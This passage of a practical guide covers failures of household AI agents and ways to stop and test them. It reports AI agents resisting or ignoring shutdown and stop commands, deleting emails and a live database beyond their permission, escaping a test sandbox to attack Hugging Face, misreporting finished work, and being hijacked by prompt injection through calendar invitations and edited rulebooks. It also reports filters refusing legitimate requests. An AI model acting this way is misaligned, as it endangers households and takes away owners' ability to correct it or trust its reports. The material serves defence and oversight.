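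Suppose the example household's agent followed these rules and had a daily job to unlock the front door at 9 a.m. for the second adult's carer. The agent goes down at 8:30 a.m. The carer borrows the neighbour's key, works until noon and leaves. At 3:10 p.m. the agent comes back, finds the missed job and runs it once. The front door unlocks while the second adult is asleep and alone, and stays unlocked until the lock maker's app locks it at 11 p.m.

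The agent might not notice the mistake, because each scheduled job in Hermes starts without the conversation from earlier runs and can't ask the owner a question. Pausing the job during the outage wouldn't help, because Hermes keeps the missed run and applies the same rules when the owner resumes the job. The owner can turn off catch-up runs, but has to know about the setting beforehand.

OpenClaw can also recover work it missed during a restart. It rechecks each job's permissions at every run, which would stop a job from unlocking the door if the owner had withdrawn permission. The check wouldn't necessarily stop a job that was late but still permitted.

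Every command that could do harm needs an expiry time, such as "unlock at 9:00, and do nothing after 9:15". The lock or the hub has to check that time at the moment of unlocking. An earlier check isn't enough because it can be out of date by then, as happened in the fault that started the October 2025 AWS outage. One of AWS's programs checked that it had the newest list of server addresses, but was then delayed for a long time. By the time it applied its list, another program had installed a newer one, which the first program overwrote. A clean-up process then deleted the old list, leaving the database with no addresses.

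*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a check that would catch many commands of this kind. The system numbers each period of authority and can reject an action from an earlier period just before it takes effect. If the household's agent controlled the door in period 41 and the hub took over in period 42, the hub would reject any command still marked 41. Shajari has tested the design in only one field. It also works only if something checks the number at the final step, and most door locks don't.

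### Giving control back

After a three-minute interruption, the hub can return the heating by itself once the waiting period is over, provided nobody has changed anything and no commands are waiting. After a longer outage, a person should supervise the return:

1. Keep the agent read-only. It can look at devices and accounts but can't change them until it has passed the waiting period and the full set of test questions.
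2. Compare the actual state of each device with the agent's memory. The readings should come from the hub or the device, and the agent should list every difference.
3. Clear expired commands. The owner deletes old jobs from the queue, checks whether a paused job will run when it resumes, and settles any interrupted payment from the log and the bank's records.
4. Settle what people changed by hand. The person who made a change decides whether it stays, and the agent updates its memory to match.
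5. Restore functions in order of risk, with a new permission for each one.

In the example household, after three days without the agent, the second and fourth steps might produce this list:

| Item | Agent's memory | Actual state | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom heating | 18°C | 21°C, set on the wall | Keep 21°C; the second adult has a cold |
| Plumber's door code | Active | Deleted by the owner | Leave it deleted |
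| Car charging | Starts at midnight | Starts when someone plugs the car in | Return to midnight |
| Breathing-machine supplies | Order due today | Ordered by phone yesterday | Mark as ordered |

Without this comparison, the agent could cool the bedroom overnight, create the door code again and order a second box of supplies. It would be following its instructions correctly, but using information three days old. If nobody can remember why a setting changed, the agent should leave it as it is until both adults have seen the list.

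The agent can start with suggestions and reminders, where a mistake does little harm. The household can then give it back control of the lights and the car's cabin heat, and a day later the main heating, within its fixed limits. Next, the agent can handle mail, with the owner approving each message at first. It regains control of payments only once the commitment list matches the bank's records, and of the front door after that.

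AWS also returned to normal in stages. Its engineers began easing the limits on new work at 11:23 a.m., removed the last of them almost two and a half hours later, and only then turned automatic switching back on. The automation that had caused the outage stayed off worldwide while they repaired the fault. A household should likewise keep any job that caused a problem switched off until it is fixed. If the agent unlocked the door at the wrong time, the carer can keep using a key until the owner has corrected the job and watched it run on a day when someone is at home.

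## When the agent is running but does not cooperate

Correcting a faulty job helps only if the agent follows the correction. An agent can pass every health check and still refuse a request, carry on after its owner says "stop", or obey somebody else. The right response depends on the cause, which the household may not know at first.

| Cause | What the household may notice | Response once the cause is known |
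|---|---|---|
| A safety filter blocks a legitimate request | A refusal or an unusually weak answer | Do the task by hand or ask another model |
| The provider's rules override the owner's instruction | One kind of request keeps failing while others work | Move that function to another provider or to the device itself |
| The agent loses or misreads an instruction | It carries on after someone tells it to stop | End the program and narrow its permissions |
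| An attacker steers it through a message | Actions that nobody asked for | Revoke its access, then remove the message and anything it left in the agent's memory |
| Stopping would keep the agent from finishing a task | It delays, or keeps working without comment | End the program from outside and tell the provider |

### Refusals caused by filters and provider rules

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Perez. The filters were meant to keep attackers from getting dangerous help, but a filter like this could also divert a frightened person's question about fumes from two cleaning products. That person should get into fresh air and phone a poison helpline. Nobody needs to revoke the agent's access, because the owner still controls it.

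A provider's rules can be harder to recognise. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers were invited to try to break six personal agents. Each agent had email, a chat account and its own storage, and could run commands on a server. Four of the six used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When a researcher asked one of these four, Quinn, about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the agent found the news and began to answer, but the provider's service cut off the reply with "An unknown error occurred". The same thing happened with a question about censorship in language models.

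The error message didn't mention a rule, so an owner could easily have taken it for an outage. Asking about another subject is a quick way to tell a rule from an outage. If requests fail on only one subject, another provider's model may be able to answer them.

An agent could also put its provider's commercial interests first, for example by buying from the provider's own shop when the owner asked for the cheapest option. This would be harder to notice than a refusal, because the shopping would still arrive. The Moonshot case is not evidence of an agent doing this.

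### Instructions to stop that have no effect

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent sort her overfull inbox. The agent had done well on a small test inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. On her real inbox, it began quickly deleting messages and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone. Yue wrote that she ran to the computer hosting the agent "like I was defusing a bomb". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

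Yue had told the agent to ask for approval first. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she believes it lost this instruction during compaction, in which an agent shortens a long conversation to fit its model's text limit. That would explain why the deletions started, but not why the new stop commands had no effect. The agent may not have read them until it finished what it was doing. An agent can lose a rule that exists only in its conversation. If the mail account had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, losing the rule would have done little damage.

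An agent can also agree to stop but be unable to. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote, because it had no way to mute incoming messages. When someone asked the same agent to keep updating and checking a file, it started two background scripts with no end point and reported that the setup was complete. Closing the chat would not have stopped either script.

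*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 publicly reported failures and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between the points where a person is involved. In one of the failures, from July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards. An owner can therefore make the same model easier to stop by setting it up to pause before each deletion instead of reporting at the end.

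Approval steps don't prevent every failure. All 12 types of failure that Wang and colleagues identified also occurred when a person was involved at every step. Their evidence comes from public reports, so it can't show how common any of these failures is.

### Messages that take over the agent

A household agent reads messages from strangers as part of its job, and the language model it runs on can mistake text in a message for an instruction from the agent's owner. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

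Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that such an attack could reach physical devices. Using only their own Google accounts, they sent a calendar invitation that contained instructions for Gemini. When the recipient asked Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation and, later in the conversation, turned on the boiler. Other invitations made it open the windows or switch on the lights. The attacker needed the victim's email address but no password or special equipment.

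The researchers described 14 attacks of this kind, including some that deleted appointments or streamed video of the victim. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical. The ratings are based on how much damage an attack could do and how easy it is to carry out, so the 73% is not a success rate.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google then added confirmations for sensitive actions, filters for planted instructions, and stricter handling of links. The researchers estimated that defences like these could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. The original invitations probably no longer work, but attackers could still target any agent that reads strangers' messages and can open a door.

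An attack can outlast the message that started it. In one case from Shapira and colleagues, an outsider persuaded an agent to keep a link to a shared rulebook in its memory, then edited the rulebook. The agent followed the new rules, removed people from a chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. In another case, an agent rejected someone posing as its owner but accepted the same person in a separate conversation. The impostor then got the agent to delete its memory files and hand over administrator access.

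Many attacks failed. One agent refused every version of an attack that hid instructions in images, coded text and fake system messages. The researchers looked for single examples of failure and did not estimate how often agents fail.

After a hijacking, the owner has to delete the message that caused it and check the agent's memory, its standing rules and every document it consults, preferably against an export from before the attack.

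### Whether models resist being switched off

An agent can't finish its task once someone switches it off, so almost any goal seems to give it a reason to stay on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can have several goals at once, and that respect for people's wishes may outweigh its reason to stay on. We therefore can't tell from the argument what real agents will do, and researchers have turned to experiments.

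Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether models resist shutdown, which Thorstad reviews in detail. They gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

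Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and given them no reason to think shutting down mattered more. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4.

Schlatter's team tested whether this instruction was still ambiguous. They told the models to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. That rate fell to 2% only when they gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others. They concluded that resistance can be hard to remove from some models.

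Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then made the instructions even clearer. Three leading models completely stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown. They also stopped when told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable model, which is hard to explain if they were trying to preserve themselves. Thorstad adds that most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models, in a single task with nothing serious at stake.

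In the newest study, *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tried to remove a different ambiguity, which is whether a request to stop is genuine. They inserted stop requests into recorded programming sessions and gave the models a tool for checking whether each request came from an authorised operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and one set of real developers' sessions.

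| Tests | Share of requests after which the model did not stop |
|---|---|
| First benchmark, all models | 0.8% |
| Second benchmark, all models | 3.6% |
| Real developers' sessions, all models | 1.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark, the worst result | 11.7% |
| The same model and benchmark without the checking tool | 47.5% |

Fable 5 always stopped on the second benchmark when it had the tool, but failed to stop 23% of the time without it. These results support the critics, since much of the apparent resistance seems to be doubt about who is asking. But doubt can't explain all of it, because 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models replied that they wanted to finish their work first. Another was told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, and treated the order as a reason to hurry.

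In most failures on the benchmarks, the model issued its next command without indicating that anything was wrong. An owner who watches only for refusals would miss these failures.

Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 requests, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. An agent that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage, for example by emailing it a stop request just before it locks the house for the night. A spoken or typed "stop" is therefore worth trying but is a poor emergency control, because the agent may ignore the owner or obey a stranger.

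### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Perez recounts that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, found a way to communicate, set up a message board and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

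Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The incident is good evidence that agents can act outside the limits their operator has set. It also shows that a defender who controls the system under attack can shut agents out without their cooperation and before anyone knows why they are there.

Unlike some of these agents, a household product doesn't normally run in a hacking test with its safeguards reduced. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could run any command and install any program, while products such as Dots and Muse ask for approval before a purchase. Biyani's team used only programming tasks and blocked the models' commands. They did not test whether an agent would try to keep its owner from asking it to stop. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

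The percentages are therefore no basis for predicting how often a household agent will ignore its owner. But the example household's agent has the same combination of access, since it also reads outside messages, holds lasting permissions and controls devices.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, for cases in which someone or something stopped an AI system while it was causing harm. He coded 1,400 incidents and excluded those in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off built into the system. Companies, agencies and courts were responsible for most of the rest.

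Perez judged that a stop would have been possible in every case. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. He describes a similar failure with an escalator at a station near Boston. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom, and people walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The man died ten days later. A guest or carer in the example household needs to know where the controls are and that they may use them without asking.

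In the other 632 incidents, the means or the authority to stop the system was missing. Overall, authority was missing more often. But for systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, the technical means was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first coded the incidents without seeing each other's answers. Perez wrote the coding rules beforehand, then settled disagreements under a fixed procedure and decided the hard cases himself. The models agreed on whether and how a stop had occurred in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60%. The count of stops is therefore more reliable than the explanation of why stops were missing. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

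The 80% figure is not the chance that a household will fail to stop its agent. Successful stops are probably underrepresented, because people are less likely to report a harm that someone prevented. Most of the incidents involved things like deepfakes and misinformation, and only about 10% involved systems that acted with much independence. Perez found just two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

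### What the law gives a private owner

Perez found seven binding sets of stop provisions among forty governance instruments. They are in the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide for halting a system while it runs. Of the other four, the Californian law requires a company to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-made content.

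The EU AI Act comes closest to what a household might want. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state, and to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use.

Most household agents probably fall outside this requirement, because high-risk systems are mainly those used in fields such as hiring, education and policing, or as safety parts of regulated products. AI in the breathing machine's safety functions might qualify, but an agent that schedules the heating normally would not. The act also requires deployers, the people or organisations using a high-risk system, to suspend it if it seems to present a risk. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers, so an owner at home has no such duty.

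Even where the requirement applies, the act doesn't define a safe state, and it gives no public authority the power to use the stop button. It also doesn't specify who has to check that every part of a system has stopped. A working button in the agent's app could stop the model, but an instruction already sent to the lock maker could still open the door.

### A stop that does not depend on the agent

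The household therefore has to arrange its own stop, and it should not need the agent's consent, credentials or network path.

Yue's stop commands were messages, so they worked only if the agent read and obeyed them. Ending the program on its host computer did not require the agent's cooperation. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, the nearest equivalent is to revoke its access at the lock maker, the bank and the mail company.

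To avoid depending on the agent's credentials, the owner uses the separate logins and recovery codes set up beforehand.

The network path is easier to overlook. A command spoken to the kitchen speaker goes through the agent, and an app on the home Wi-Fi may depend on a hub that the agent can reconfigure. A phone using mobile data avoids both, and a key or wall control needs no network.

The owner also has to close every route the agent has to a device. Perez points out that an agent that loses one tool may try again, use another tool or send the task through a different channel. If the agent can open the front door through both the lock maker's cloud and the home hub, it can still use one after the owner revokes its access to the other.

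### What to do, in order

Suppose the front door unlocks by itself. The owner tells the agent to lock it, and the agent replies that it has. A few minutes later the door unlocks again. The cause could be a forgotten instruction, a planted message or a fault, but the owner doesn't need to know which yet.

1. **Make people safe by manual control.** The owner locks the door by hand and takes the batteries out of the lock while the bolt is extended, so that the agent can't move it. The inside handle still opens the door. Someone checks on the second adult, sets the heating at the wall and calls the police if an intruder may be involved.
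2. **Revoke access at the accounts.** Using a phone on mobile data, the owner starts with email and then removes the agent from the lock maker's and carmaker's accounts. The owner also freezes the agent's payment card. Some permissions may keep working for up to an hour, which is one reason to secure the door first.
3. **Disconnect.** If the agent runs on a computer at home, the owner unplugs its network cable and turns off its Wi-Fi. If it runs on the provider's servers, the owner can disconnect the hub or, if necessary, the router. This protects devices that use the home network, but not the bank account or the car, which has its own mobile connection. Before turning off the router, someone should check whether a medical alarm or the household's phone needs it.
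4. **Preserve the logs.** The owner saves the agent's conversation and task history, downloads the lock's record of openings and photographs any error messages. The copies belong somewhere the agent can't reach.
5. **Investigate.** The owner compares the agent's account with records from the devices and the bank, looks for suspicious messages or changed rules, and contacts the provider. The agent gets no access back until the household knows the cause or has removed the permission that made the damage possible.

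Anyone in the house, including a guest, can take the first step. The second step requires logins, so the household's other adult should have their own. If two people are at home, one can revoke access while the other deals with the door and the heating.

Deleting the agent or resetting everything before the fourth step can destroy the evidence, and the agent's own report is a weak substitute for it. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent claimed to have deleted a secret email, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox. The agent had only wiped its own mail setup, leaving itself without email.

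### When an abrupt stop does harm

Operators shut down a chemical plant in a fixed sequence, because cutting everything off at once can cause the chemical release they are trying to prevent. Perez argues that stopping an AI agent midway through some tasks may also do harm.

The most dangerous way to stop a household agent is to turn off the electricity at the main switch. This stops the heating and leaves any breathing machine on its battery, if it has one. An agent on the provider's servers keeps running and can still use the bank account and the car. If the agent runs on a home computer, a sudden loss of power can also damage the logs, so unplugging the network cable is usually better. But if a program is destroying files on that computer, the owner should end the program or, if that fails, switch the computer off.

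A moving self-driving car needs its own controlled stop. Passengers should use the car's stop control or contact its operator, and should never try to cut its power or connection.

Revoking the agent's access can also interrupt payments and bookings, though these are less urgent. The agent may have moved the rent money out of savings but not yet paid the landlord, or cancelled one carer but not yet booked the next. If the agent is only mismanaging the calendar, the owner can take a few minutes to note what is unfinished and move the heating to its own schedule before revoking access. If it is opening doors or sending money to strangers, the owner should stop it immediately and deal with the unfinished tasks afterwards.

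Software updates need similar care. A heat pump that loses power halfway through an update may not start again, so if the agent has begun one, the household should let the update finish unless the pump itself is putting someone in danger.

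## Testing what happens without the agent

The keys, stored schedules, paper instructions and emergency steps that replace the agent may not work if no one has tried them. The neighbour's key may not fit the new lock, or the thermostat may have lost its schedule in an update. A household can find such problems by causing small failures on purpose, starting with ones that can't hurt anyone.

### Causing failures deliberately

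Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers do this because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. The example household's agent might fail twice a month and a pipe might burst once in twenty years, so nobody would learn much by waiting for both to happen together. People can also repeat an injected fault after a repair to check that the repair worked.

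Chaos engineering is fault injection in a live system that people are using. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's own service. The best known, Chaos Monkey, switched off servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to deal with the consequences. A household can also run tests when someone is there to help, but at first it should choose which failures to cause instead of causing them at random. Netflix had thousands of servers and risked interrupting a film, but a random failure in the household could affect its only front door or the breathing machine someone sleeps with.

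Each test needs a written prediction, such as "When the agent stops, the hub will take over the heating within 15 minutes." Without one, people tend to accept whatever happened as a pass. Testers also need a way to end the test that doesn't depend on the part they disabled.

The test result should come from a record the agent can't change. When Xu interrupted agents' actions, a separate record at the receiving end showed what had happened, whatever the agents' own logs contained. For the household, that record could be the bank statement or readings from the hub's independent thermometer.

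### Five tests in order of risk

The household should pass each test before trying the next.

| Test | Preparation | Pass mark | When to abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through on paper | Print the instructions, the list of automations and the latest daily summary | Someone who didn't set up the system finds every key, tap and control without help | The walk-through reveals a danger that needs fixing now, such as a smoke alarm with no battery |
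| Simulated devices | Copy the hub's rules to a separate installation that has no login to any real device | Every simulated device reaches its safe state in time, three times in a row | A command reaches a real device |
| One function disconnected | Choose a mild day, tell everyone, and have the manual control ready | The device reaches its safe state in time and later returns to normal correctly | Someone is cold, locked out or distressed, or a second function fails |
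| Planned evening without the agent | Pay anything due, charge the batteries, and tell the carer and the neighbour | Both adults get in, keep warm and go to bed without using the agent | A room falls below 16°C, the breathing machine has a problem, or a real alarm sounds |
| Unannounced drill | Agree on a month, forbidden times and a word that ends the drill | People do the right things in time, using only what is in the house | Someone uses the word, feels ill or faces a real emergency |

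In the walk-through, one person reads out a failure and another goes to where they would deal with it. Pointing to the stop tap is better evidence that someone knows where it is than describing it, because people can feel sure about a tap they have never touched. The carer should take a turn, since they may be the one in the house when something breaks. An hour of this may also reveal that the neighbour with the spare key is away for the same three weeks as the owner.

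Home Assistant, the program on the household's hub, can run on a second computer with simulated devices. There the owner can make a thermostat go offline, respond late, return an error or report yesterday's temperature. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models in simulated homes with up to 135 devices and found that they handled direct commands fairly well but were unreliable on automations and in complex homes. A test with three lamps would miss both problems, so the owner's copy should include every device under its real name.

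The simulated clock should also keep running while the agent thinks. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home with a robot and connected devices, time advances with every action and hazards develop on their own. A leak in the household's simulation should likewise keep adding 20 litres a minute, so a correct plan that takes the agent five minutes to work out still leaves 100 litres on the floor.

When the household moves on to real devices, it should start with a lamp, then test the heating on a mild afternoon, and test the front door last, with someone inside. The owner should remove the agent's permission to control the device but leave the device powered, because cutting the power would test a different failure.

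Some devices need their own tests. A wet cloth on the leak sensor tests the water valve. The button on a smoke alarm tests the sound and the link to the other alarms, but not the smoke sensor. Nobody should test the breathing machine by cutting its power while its user is asleep. The supplier can explain how to check the battery in the daytime, with the user awake and someone else in the room.

For the planned evening, the owner withdraws the agent's permissions at six o'clock and restores them the next morning. The household can also turn off the router for one hour, after checking that no medical alarm or phone depends on it. Both adults write down each time they try to use the agent. That list is often more useful than the pass mark because it includes small jobs nobody thought to put on the grid of functions. The first evening can be in spring, but another should follow in winter, when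 the house needs heating.

A planned evening without the agent is easier than a real outage because everyone knows when it will end. An unannounced drill tests whether people notice the failure and remember what to do. Everyone must have agreed to take part, and only the timing should be a surprise. The person in charge begins by saying "This is a drill", never uses real smoke, and makes sure nobody calls the emergency services. Two drills a year would be reasonable, since people forget procedures within months. There should be another after a change of lock, provider or carer.

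### Two studies of agents during home failures

In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (October 2026), Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez of Oregon State University tested how well agents repair a house after something goes wrong. They scored six models on 25 failure-response cases, drawn from a set of 50 that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and the researchers checked by hand. The set covered ten kinds of trouble, including power failures, cloud outages, conflicting sensor readings and updates that need undoing.

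Each model answered directly, with an optimised prompt, and with each of two agent methods, ReAct and Reflexion. In ReAct, the model reasons, acts and looks at the result before its next step. Reflexion adds written reflections on what went wrong.

The score, called F1, compares the model's commands with a list of correct ones and drops when commands are missing or unnecessary. If a repair needs four commands and the model gives three, of which two are right, it scores 57%. Scores in the study ranged from 33.2% to 48.6%. A workable repair that differed from the list may have lost points, so these scores don't mean that the models failed more than half of the cases.

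The researchers concluded that agent methods did better than direct answers on these cases, but 25 cases are too few to show it. The best result, from a Grok model using ReAct, was 48.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10 points. The same model scored 47.0% when it answered directly, with an interval almost as wide. Across all six models, the agent methods beat direct answers in only seven of 12 comparisons. Since every method was tested on the same cases, comparing the methods case by case might have given a clearer answer, but the study reports only a separate interval for each score.

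By contrast, the best score on 250 ordinary commands that involved several devices was 89.9%. An owner who has watched an agent run the lights and heating well for a year therefore knows little about how it would handle a power cut.

The second study, *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (November 2026), focused on power cuts. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez connected nine models to a live Home Assistant installation with simulated devices. The agents got four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. During the cut they had to save power for critical devices, with an electric car's battery as the reserve. When power returned, some devices came back switched off, with the wrong setting or not at all, and the agent had to restore them.

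Each of the nine models ran from 15 starting conditions at each of the three warning times, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt optimised by software, for a total of 810 runs. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the basic prompt first and the optimised prompt second, averaged over the three warning times.

| Model | Faults fixed afterwards | Critical power demand met | Car battery left |
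|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96% → 94% | 93% → 77% | 15% → 20% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 94% → 94% | 84% → 62% | 20% → 28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% → 85% | 96% → 88% | 8% → 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81% → 89% | 96% → 85% | 16% → 20% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76% → 72% | 93% → 94% | 9% → 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% → 29% | 95% → 87% | 7% → 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37% → 4% | 92% → 94% | 7% → 7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 30% → 23% | 93% → 91% | 7% → 8% |
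| GPT-5 nano | 20% → 13% | 93% → 89% | 6% → 8% |

With the basic prompt, the share of faults fixed ranged from 20% to 96%, depending on the model. The results also depended on warning time. The researchers treated a 30% charge as the minimum for driving away from a disaster. With four hours' warning and the basic prompt, three models ended the power cut with an average charge above that level. With one hour's warning or none, no model did so with either prompt.

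With the optimised prompt, Qwen's remaining battery rose from 20% to 28%, but the share of critical demand it met fell from 84% to 62%. With no warning, it met 47%. Five other models also clearly kept more battery and met less critical demand. Someone who checked only the battery would have thought the new prompt was better. A household with a breathing machine might prefer the old one, so it should repeat all its tests after any change of prompt or model, including tests of functions that nobody meant to change.

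The recordings of the runs show mistakes that averages hide. The model gpt-oss-20b switched off a refrigerator that the system had labelled as critical. GPT-5 mini tried to restore a television plug that hadn't reconnected. It sent a message that marked the plug as "online", then used that status as proof that the plug was working. A household that tested the repair by checking the same status page would wrongly count it as a success. GPT-5 nano treated a disaster alert as a software fault and set out to file a bug report.

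The models were small or inexpensive, every device was simulated, and all the scored runs took place in one test home. The leading agents of late 2026 may do much better. Neither study tested whether people could manage without the agent, but the recordings are a good source of faults for a household to try.

### Which faults agents handle badly

Agents cope much better with an error message than with a believable wrong answer. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups by changing the responses they received from their tools. On average, they passed about nine in ten tests when a tool failed openly, but only about half when it returned bad data.

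*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of 400 tasks when every tool worked, 49% when a tool failed once with an error, and 27% when the tool stayed broken. When a tool returned a value in the right format but with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock, the model completed about 6%. A prompt warning it about faulty tools raised this to between 25% and 28%. Such a warning is worth including in a household agent's standing instructions, but it won't replace an independent thermometer.

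Persistent faults also do more damage than brief ones. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools that could delay, lose or alter a reply, or replace it with an error. They took the mix of faults from problem reports in 1,774 open-source projects, and about 91% of the injected faults were permanent, meaning they last until someone repairs them.

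The average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet about 93% of the runs with faults still finished. The agents mostly degraded silently, continuing to work but delivering worse results. The larger of the two models (120 billion parameters) tolerated faults no better than the smaller one (20 billion). People report lasting problems more often than brief ones, so the study is a harsh test rather than an estimate of everyday conditions.

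A Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It was first published in February 2026 with a set of twelve measures, and the revised version covers 15 models. When the researchers injected faults with a probability of 20%, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. The results probably differ because the two groups used different faults and different models. Retrying can get past an occasional error but not a tool that stays broken, and a household that loses its lock maker's cloud for a day is closer to the second case. The Princeton group also tested commercial models, some of them from 2026, while Iannillo's group used two open ones.

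Rabanser and colleagues found a bigger weakness in consistency. They ran each task five times and scored it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the user knows what to expect. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Scores were low even for the newest models. The household should therefore repeat each sample request and require the agent to pass every time. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would get five in a row right only 59% of the time.

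Some of the models in the Princeton study also did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction. In Gupta's tests of older models, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests contained synonyms, distracting details or corrections. The owner may have unconsciously learned which phrases the agent understands, so the second adult and the carer should make the test requests in their own words.

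The agent also shouldn't judge whether the house passed. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on records of normal and abnormal homes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an older model, was right 66.1% of the time about problems visible in a single snapshot, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together. Its accuracy was only 57.8% on problems that take a sequence of events to recognise, such as a humidifier running while the air keeps getting drier.

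### A test matrix for the example household

The time limits here are examples. Each should be shorter than the function's time to harm under bad conditions.

| Function | Fault | Expected safe state | Time limit | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting indoors | The owner's phone is dead on a winter night | The door stays locked from outside until the neighbour's key opens it | 15 minutes | Owner and neighbour |
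| Driving | The same dead phone | The card key unlocks and starts the car | 5 minutes | Either adult |
| Heating | The agent is unavailable | The hub's stored schedule holds 18°C | 15 minutes to switch | Nobody; the hub switches |
| Leak protection | The internet is down and the sensor gets wet | The valve closes by itself | 1 minute | Nobody |
| Smoke alarm | The agent, hub and internet are all off | Every alarm sounds, and the front door opens from inside | Alarms at once; everyone out in 2 minutes | Everyone at home |
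| Stopping a leak | A guest is alone and the valve has failed | The stop tap is closed | 5 minutes | Guest |
| Medicine, wages and bills | The agent is gone for three weeks | Someone starts every task on the commitment list in time | Each task's last day to start | Second adult |
| Heating | The agent gives a wrong answer: it reports 20°C in a cold room | The hub returns to its stored schedule and alerts both adults | 2 hours below 16°C | The hub, then either adult |
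| A connected lamp | The agent refuses a stop command | The lamp is off, and nothing can switch it on remotely | 1 minute by hand; 1 hour for permissions to end | Both adults |
| Payment | The agent stops just after sending money | One payment at the bank, and a log entry that matches it | 1 day | Owner |

For the dead-phone test, the owner leaves the phone in a drawer and may not use any code sent to it. The owner can take the test in daylight, wearing a coat, while someone indoors times it.

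During the test, someone who knows the house should wait in another room without helping the guest. The guest finds a card on the floor that reads "Water is coming through the ceiling" and has only the instructions on the wall to follow. If the guest goes to the wrong tap, the instructions are at fault, and the household should improve them before testing another guest.

A household can test a three-week loss of the agent without giving it up for three weeks. The second adult takes the latest daily summary and works through the calendar one day at a time, while the owner answers no questions. For each task, the second adult opens the account or finds the phone number, and prepares the payment without sending it. At least one task should be real, such as phoning the pharmacy to ask how long a repeat order takes, because people doing an exercise on paper tend to assume that the login works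 and that someone answers the phone.

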